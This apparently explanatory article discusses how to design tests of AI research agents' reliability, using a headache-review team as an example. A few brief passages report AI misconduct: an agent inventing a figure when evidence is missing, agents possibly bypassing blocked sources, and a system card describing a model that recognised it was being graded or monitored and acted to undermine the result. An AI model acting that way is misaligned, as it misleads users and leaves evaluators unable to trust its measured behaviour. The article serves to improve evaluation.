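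Two of the tests weight errors by their importance. ResearchRubrics deducts at most 5 points for a fault, the same number it awards for the most important merit. DRACO typically deducts 10 to 25 points for faults outside medicine, but up to 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation, which can reduce an otherwise good report's score to zero, the minimum for a task. But DRACO's headline figure is an average over 100 tasks, so if a report that would have scored 80% gets zero, the average falls by only 0.8 points.

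None of the teams describes a set of questions whose correct answer is that the evidence doesn't exist. DRACO was less likely to include such questions because it kept only tasks on which experts would agree about what makes a good answer. ResearchRubrics has deliberately vague tasks, but vagueness is a different problem from missing evidence. This gap matters because an agent that can't find a figure may make one up, as the invented fund return suggests, and a checklist that requires only that the report contain a figure would give the agent credit for it.

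### One run per task, and who does the testing

An agent can write a good report one day and a poor one the next, but these tests give little evidence of how often that happens. ResearchRubrics covers 303 reports from three agents on 101 tasks, which implies one report per agent on each task. Zhang and colleagues ran MiroFlow three times but did not publish how much the results varied.

*DRACO* gives its scores with a margin of 0.2 to 0.4 points, based on grading the same reports five times. This margin reflects how consistent the judge is, but it doesn't account for variation in the agent's research or the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks. If the difference between two agents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average difference is 20/√100, or 2 points. The 0.8-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's agent could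 then easily be due to chance. Perplexity says its agent stayed in first place when it repeated the research, not just the grading, but gives no scores for those runs.

LiveResearchBench is even less suited to measuring reliability. It allowed new attempts when a report failed or was of low quality, to get the best from each system. That is reasonable for finding out what an agent can do, but a user may not recognize a poor report, and so may not ask for another.

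Several teams also compete in their own tests. Perplexity's agent came first on the company's test, DRACO. An older version had come last of three on ResearchRubrics, a test from Scale AI, which had no agent of its own in the comparison. Deerflow+, Wang and colleagues' improved version of an open-source agent, came third on their test, LiveResearchBench. AFM, a model that members of the OPPO team had helped develop, came tenth of 13 on quality in the team's test, FINDER. A good result on one's own test doesn't prove bias, and Perplexity published its tasks and criteria, so a competitor can repeat the test with a different judge.

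## How should a test of research reliability be designed?

A test of research reliability should give AI systems requests that researchers actually make, check each claim in the resulting reports, and report several measures separately. Suppose a team of headache specialists, none of whom sells AI tools, wants to know which systems can draft literature reviews in their field. Most of the steps would be the same in chemistry or history.

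### Choosing the tasks

The team collects real requests from people such as hospital librarians, doctors and grant applicants over several months, then draws 100 at random. Selecting hard cases, as Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO did, would distort the error rate. The team removes private details but keeps the original wording, even when it is vague.

Some requests in the test should have no good answer. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) found that 376 of Cochrane's active reviews, or 8.7%, contained no eligible studies in August 2010. *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* gives the share in a sample of reviews from 2014 as 7% for Cochrane reviews and 1% for most others.

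A random sample of 100 requests would therefore include only a few that have no answer, too few to measure how often a system fails on them. If there were nine and the system handled all of them well, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 28%. The team instead uses 100 main requests that all have an answer and adds 25 that don't. If the system handles all 25 well, the upper limit falls to 11%. In any overall average, the team weights the 25 to match the share of real requests that have no answer.

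Some reviews accept only randomized trials, so weaker evidence may exist even when a review finds no eligible studies. In that case, a good answer would say that nobody has run such a trial and describe the weaker evidence. The team also repeats the literature search just before the test, in case someone has published a new study.

### Fixing the evidence

The team needs its own copies of sources because web pages change. Chaganti saved 63 papers and everything they cited as a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, along with a hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the files. Because the collection included every cited source, a missing citation had to be a failure of searching or writing. But only 656 of the documents had their full text, and a checker can't verify a detailed figure from an abstract.

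Many commercial agents search the live web and can't be confined to a fixed collection, so the team runs a second version of the test there. Software saves every cited page as soon as a report is finished. In both versions, the team blocks existing reviews that answer the question and reads the agents' logs for ways they may have bypassed the block.

A fixed collection also lets evaluators test how agents handle misleading evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) keeps the question, the true records and the search tool the same, and adds one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer. It then counts how many of an agent's previously correct answers change to the false one. Agents that adopted the false answer had searched less and covered fewer of the true records. The headache team could add a press release that exaggerates a drug's benefit. If a report repeated the exaggeration and cited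 the press release, the claim would pass a check that its source supports it but fail a check that it is true.

### Checking the claims

The team first decides what counts as one claim. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, use whole sentences because software makes mistakes when it splits them further. A sentence fails if any part of it fails. Long sentences are therefore more likely to fail, so the checkers should record which part failed.

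The team draws 30 claims at random from each report to measure error rates. It also checks every dose and every claim in the conclusion, where mistakes do the most harm, but doesn't count these extra checks in the error rates. In Huang and colleagues' test set, 27% of the claims that they had not deliberately falsified were unsupported. They had mostly chosen claims for their importance and risk, so the rate for whole reports could be quite different.

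Each claim gets three verdicts, on whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. Software checks that the source exists by comparing every field of the reference with public indexes. A checker judges support by reading only the cited source. A checker judges truth by searching the wider literature, and marks the claim as true, false or unsettled. Ideally a different person does this last check, because someone who has just read a convincing source may not look much further.

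Specialists make many mistakes when they check research reports. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check reports on questions the specialists had proposed. The claims they checked included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

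The specialists then saw an AI checker's verdicts and evidence and could change their minds. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%. In the first round, specialists switched to the correct verdict on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the checker right. They kept their correct verdict on 19 of the 23 claims where the checker was wrong. But no verdict improved on the 16 claims that both had judged wrongly. Some of the overall gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

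The headache specialists should therefore record their own verdicts first, then review the AI checker's evidence wherever the two disagree. Including claims with known answers, without telling the specialists which ones they are, shows how often the specialists still err. When only a model judge has graded a claim, the team corrects the rates for the judge's measured errors. Verdicts will change as new evidence appears, so the team gives each set of verdicts a version number. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

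### Grading errors by consequence

A misspelled name and a wrong dose shouldn't count equally. The team can grade each error by what would happen if a reader relied on it:

| Grade | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could change the conclusion or a treatment decision | Reports that a drug prevented attacks when the trial found no effect |
| Moderate | Changes the size or certainty of a finding | Presents a 12-week result as lasting a year |
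| Minor | Would not change what a reader does | Misspells an author's name |

Graders won't always agree. Across seven studies of quotation errors in medicine, Baethge and Jergas report an average agreement (κ) of 0.73, and agreement may be better for major errors than for minor ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, two graders rated the importance of 613 facts and disagreed on 15.2%, for which the study used the lower grade. Applying that rule to errors would make some serious ones look minor, so a third specialist should settle disagreements about them.

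An error's severity is also different from how easy it is to notice. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in papers at three levels, from subtle to blatant, but a subtle error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, can be the most dangerous.

The consequences of an error also depend on the reader. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), one human-written summary recommended "inhalation of 100%" without naming oxygen. A specialist would fill in the missing word, but a patient might not. The specialists also objected to doses that researchers had tested but regulators had not approved. A claim about such a dose can be true and well supported but still mislead a doctor, so the team should grade consequences even for claims that pass the other checks.

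### Scoring omissions and abstentions

Before seeing any reports, the specialists list the facts that each review must contain and mark each as critical, supporting or peripheral. Graders then look for each fact in the report instead of doing an open-ended search for gaps, which models do badly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

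Specialists may call almost everything important. In the clinical-notes study, only 54 of the 613 facts counted as peripheral. A limit of, say, five critical facts per question would make specialists choose the most important ones. If a report contains an important fact that the specialists forgot, they should add it to the list and grade every report again.

A test of abstention needs to measure both how often a system gives a firm answer to an unanswerable question and how often it declines an answerable one. If it measured only the first, a system that always declined would get a perfect score.

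The team should also test its graders. It can give them reports with planted errors and deletions, mixed with clean copies, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did. Without clean copies, a grader who objects to everything would look excellent. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many of the systems' other objections were justified.

### Repeated runs and human researchers

Each system should do every task several times, to show how much its reports vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency as the average over all tasks of

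(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task on which every run succeeds, or every run fails, scores 1. A task on which half the runs succeed scores 0.

Suppose two systems each succeed in 60% of their runs on 100 tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and fails on the other 40, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, and its consistency approaches 0.04 over many runs. Users can learn which tasks to give the first system, but not the second. The measure overestimates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, a system that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

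Repeating tasks improves the precision of the average score less than adding new ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, whereas adding tasks can keep reducing it. The headache team could therefore run each task five times, have specialists check one run chosen at random, and have software and a model judge check the other four.

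Human researchers should do at least some of the same tasks, with the same sources and a realistic deadline. Otherwise nobody will know whether a 5% error rate is good. The graders shouldn't know who wrote which report, but they may guess. The headache specialists associated error-free writing with AI and expected people to make grammatical mistakes. An editor can reduce these clues by correcting the spelling and putting every report in the same format. Adding a third group, made up of researchers who work with the AI system, would better reflect how people use these tools.

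### A reporting format that keeps the measures apart

The invented results below show how two systems can suit different users.

| Measure | System A | System B | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources that exist | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Cited claims that the source supports | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| Claims that are false | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Critical facts included | 60% | 82% | 75% |
| Unanswerable questions given a firm answer | 8% | 32% | 4% |
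| Answerable questions declined | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| Reports with a serious error | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| Consistency over five runs | 0.81 | 0.52 | not measured |

System A is cautious and leaves out a lot, while System B is more complete but often answers when it shouldn't. Each figure also needs a margin of error, and the table needs to list the date, the exact model version, its settings and tools, and the number of tasks.

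In August 2025, OpenAI published a smaller set of separate measures for GPT-5, based on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o made false claims at nearly the same rate, 12.7% and 12.9%. But o3 made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and slightly more of its responses contained a major false claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The rate of false claims alone would not have shown these differences.

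### When one serious error fails a report

A report should fail if two specialists independently confirm a serious error in it, however good the rest is, but never for minor errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses similar "critical gates" for scanned financial documents, including exact amounts, correct units and valid evidence. For a headache review, the gates could be that it correctly states the direction of each main effect, the doses and the patients studied, and that the sources behind its conclusion exist.

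Averages hide this kind of failure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

The rule does favor short reports. If each claim has a 0.1% chance of being a serious error, a report with 30 claims fails about 3% of the time and one with 100 claims about 10%. The failure rate should therefore always appear next to the share of critical facts that the reports include.

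### The case for a single score

A hospital that can buy only one system has to combine the table's measures into one decision, and if the testers don't provide a formula, readers will invent their own. Separate measures can also mislead. With 400 characters of each source, Chaganti's small model supported 45% of its claims with its citations and cited 40% of the relevant papers when it had found the papers itself. When it had received the right papers, it supported only 37% of its claims but cited 63% of the relevant papers. Chaganti multiplies support by coverage, which gives the second setup the higher score, 0.23 to 0.18.

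A long list of benchmark scores may also contain less information than it appears to. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that fills in missing scores using only two factors.

But any formula includes a judgment about what matters. A system with 90% support and 40% coverage has the same product, 0.36, as a system with 60% for both. Someone who wants a few trustworthy papers to start from would choose the first, and someone writing a systematic review might choose neither. The two-factor pattern also describes scores on ordinary benchmarks, and rare serious errors hardly affect an average score. The best compromise is to rule out systems with too many serious errors, publish all the measures for the rest, and let users apply their own weights.

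### How many claims and reports?

Suppose the checkers find no errors in *n* independent claims. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit,

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 error-free claims, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single error raises the first figure to 473. If the team has five critical gates and wants 95% confidence across all of them, it can allow a 1% chance of a wrong conclusion on each, which requires 459 error-free cases per gate.

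The same rule applies to whole reports. If none of 100 reports contains a serious error, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. If the headache team's checkers notice only 60% of errors, finding none in 300 claims shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

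Claims in the same report are also related. If an agent misreads one important trial, several of its sentences will be wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the standard correction from survey research. Let *B* be the number of claims checked per report and ρ the within-report correlation, which is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between reports. The total number of claims is then worth only

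total / (1 + ρ(*B* − 1))

independent ones. With 100 reports, 30 claims from each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 3,000 claims carry as much information as about 770. At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 1.5 points, almost twice the 0.8 points that a calculation ignoring the correlation would give.

| Reports | Claims checked per report | Total claims | Equivalent independent claims | Margin at a 5% error rate |
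|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 769 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 1.4 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 | 1.1 points |

Checking more claims in the same 100 reports soon stops helping, and even an unlimited number would give no more information than 1,000 independent claims. Checking fewer claims in each of more reports is a much better use of the specialists' time. The rule of three is also weaker when claims are related. If specialists find no errors in 300 claims from ten reports, that gives only about as much information as 77 independent claims, so the upper limit on the error rate is nearly 4% instead of 1%.

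The team should measure the correlation in a pilot, because 0.1 is an assumption and the real value could easily be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a correlation of 0.258 among AI responses to the same prompt, so its 2,400 responses gave only as much information as about 407 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the standard error grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1.

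When two systems do the same tasks, the team should compare them task by task. A hard request lowers both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less than it would if each system had different tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ, the team needs about

7.85 × ω² / δ²

tasks, where ω is the standard deviation of the difference from task to task. With an ω of 33 points, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 tasks, and 100 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points. If ω is 15 points, which is plausible for a score that averages 30 claims, 100 tasks can detect a gap of about 4 points.

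A test of this size cannot measure very rare errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed by concentrating on the kinds of input where failures cluster. It measured error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% precisely, but only for small models on school mathematics problems. Software can generate and grade an unlimited number of those problems, whereas there is no equivalent supply of literature reviews.

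### Does the test predict errors in real use?

A careful test can still fail to predict what happens when researchers use a system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented uses of AI in education, healthcare and software engineering and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often proved unreliable. Failures are probably more likely to be documented than successes, so these cases don't show how common the problem is. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that correcting a test's answer key won't solve the problem, because an accurate key doesn't establish that scores are related to anything outside the test.

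The headache team can check this by following real reviews that researchers draft with each system over the next six months. It should audit a random sample of claims from every system, with equal effort and without knowing the test scores. Counting only the errors that users report could make the worse system look better. Suppose 4% of System A's claims are wrong and its wary users notice a quarter of those errors, while 6% of System B's are wrong and its trusting users notice a tenth. Users would report errors in 1% of A's claims and 0.6% of B's. Researchers may also give harder questions to the system they trust more, so assigning systems to questions at random would make the comparison fairer.

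The audit can then show whether the systems have similar error rates in real use and rank in the same order. If the test found that 5% of a system's claims were false, for example, the rate in real use should also be close to 5%. With only a handful of systems, the rankings could match by chance, so the team should also compare kinds of request. If the test found the most errors in questions about drug interactions, real reviews should show the same.

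The test should also add to what researchers already know, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* calls *incremental validity*. If a general capability index predicts later errors as well as a separate test of sourcing does, there is little reason to run the separate test.

Comparing a test with other tests is a faster way to check it than waiting for real errors, but two tests can agree because they share a flaw. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests meant to measure similar things agree, and whether their results can be distinguished from those of tests of other things.

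The team can also examine the failures, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends. If half the unsupported claims cite paywalled papers that the checkers couldn't open, the score largely measures the checkers' access to papers.

### Cost, secrecy and new models

Specialists' time is the main constraint. Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 hours of expert time checking 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking 30 claims in each of 100 reports would take around 1,270 hours for each system. Checking ten claims per report would take about 420 hours and widen the margin of error only from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

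Software is much cheaper. Huang and colleagues' AI checker cost $1.16 per claim and agreed with their final verdicts 83% of the time. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and agreement to 76%. Running the agents is also fairly cheap. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for more than 21,000 runs, or about $2 each. Long research reports may cost more.

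The team has to keep most of its tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. Secrecy can't be complete, since the developer of a commercial system receives every task that the team sends to it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, so the team can publish its method and a few examples at the start, replace a quarter of the tasks in each round, and release the old tasks with the reports, logs and verdicts. Most developers of research agents don't publish this much. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published their code but only 38% had published the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

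New models can also arrive before the specialists finish. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on leaderboards by November. The team can publish the results of the automatic checks within days and add the specialists' verdicts later, marked as a separate stage. It should also rerun at least one older system in each round. If that system's score rises, the test has probably become easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because the company's graders, data and policies change.

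### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may check its citations more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes cases in which the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, and some in which it acted on that reasoning in a way that undermined the result. These cases come from tests of alignment, not citations, but OpenAI's warning that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings applies here too.

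The headache team can make its test harder to recognize by using real requests in their original wording, sending them through the same product that researchers use, and never mentioning grades. Blocked pages and planted documents could still reveal that it is a test. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test will find some cases where the model recognized it, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down. The audit of real reviews is the best check. If a system makes far more errors in real reviews than on similar questions in the test, either it behaves differently when tested or the test is unrealistic in some other way.

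### Tests built by users

Few laboratories can afford all this, but users can build smaller tests of their own. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), published in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), argues that journalists should do so. In the summer of 2025, a Northwestern University project brought together 23 journalists to plan a benchmark for news work. They chose six uses: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarizing, adapting content to other formats, background research and fact-checking. They also found that newsrooms differ so much that one test can hardly represent them all, and that sharing data would raise problems of confidentiality and cost.

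CJR therefore recommends that newsrooms also design their own "fail tests" for the tasks they care about most. Its example is GPT-5, which OpenAI had promoted for better reasoning about images. In CJR's tests, the model was slightly better at working out who took a photo, when and where. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at identifying locations. A newsroom that relied on OpenAI's claim, or on either test alone, could have chosen the wrong model for its work.

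A research group can do the same with 20 questions that it has already investigated thoroughly. Its members know the literature, so they will quickly notice missing papers and wrong conclusions. The questions can come from unpublished work, which no model has seen in training, if the group is willing to share them with the system's developer. People tend to remember the questions that went badly, so the group should choose from a complete list of past projects, not from memory.

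A test of 20 reviews is better at ruling a system out than at approving it. One invented trial is enough to show that the system can invent trials, but even if all 20 reviews are free of serious errors, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.
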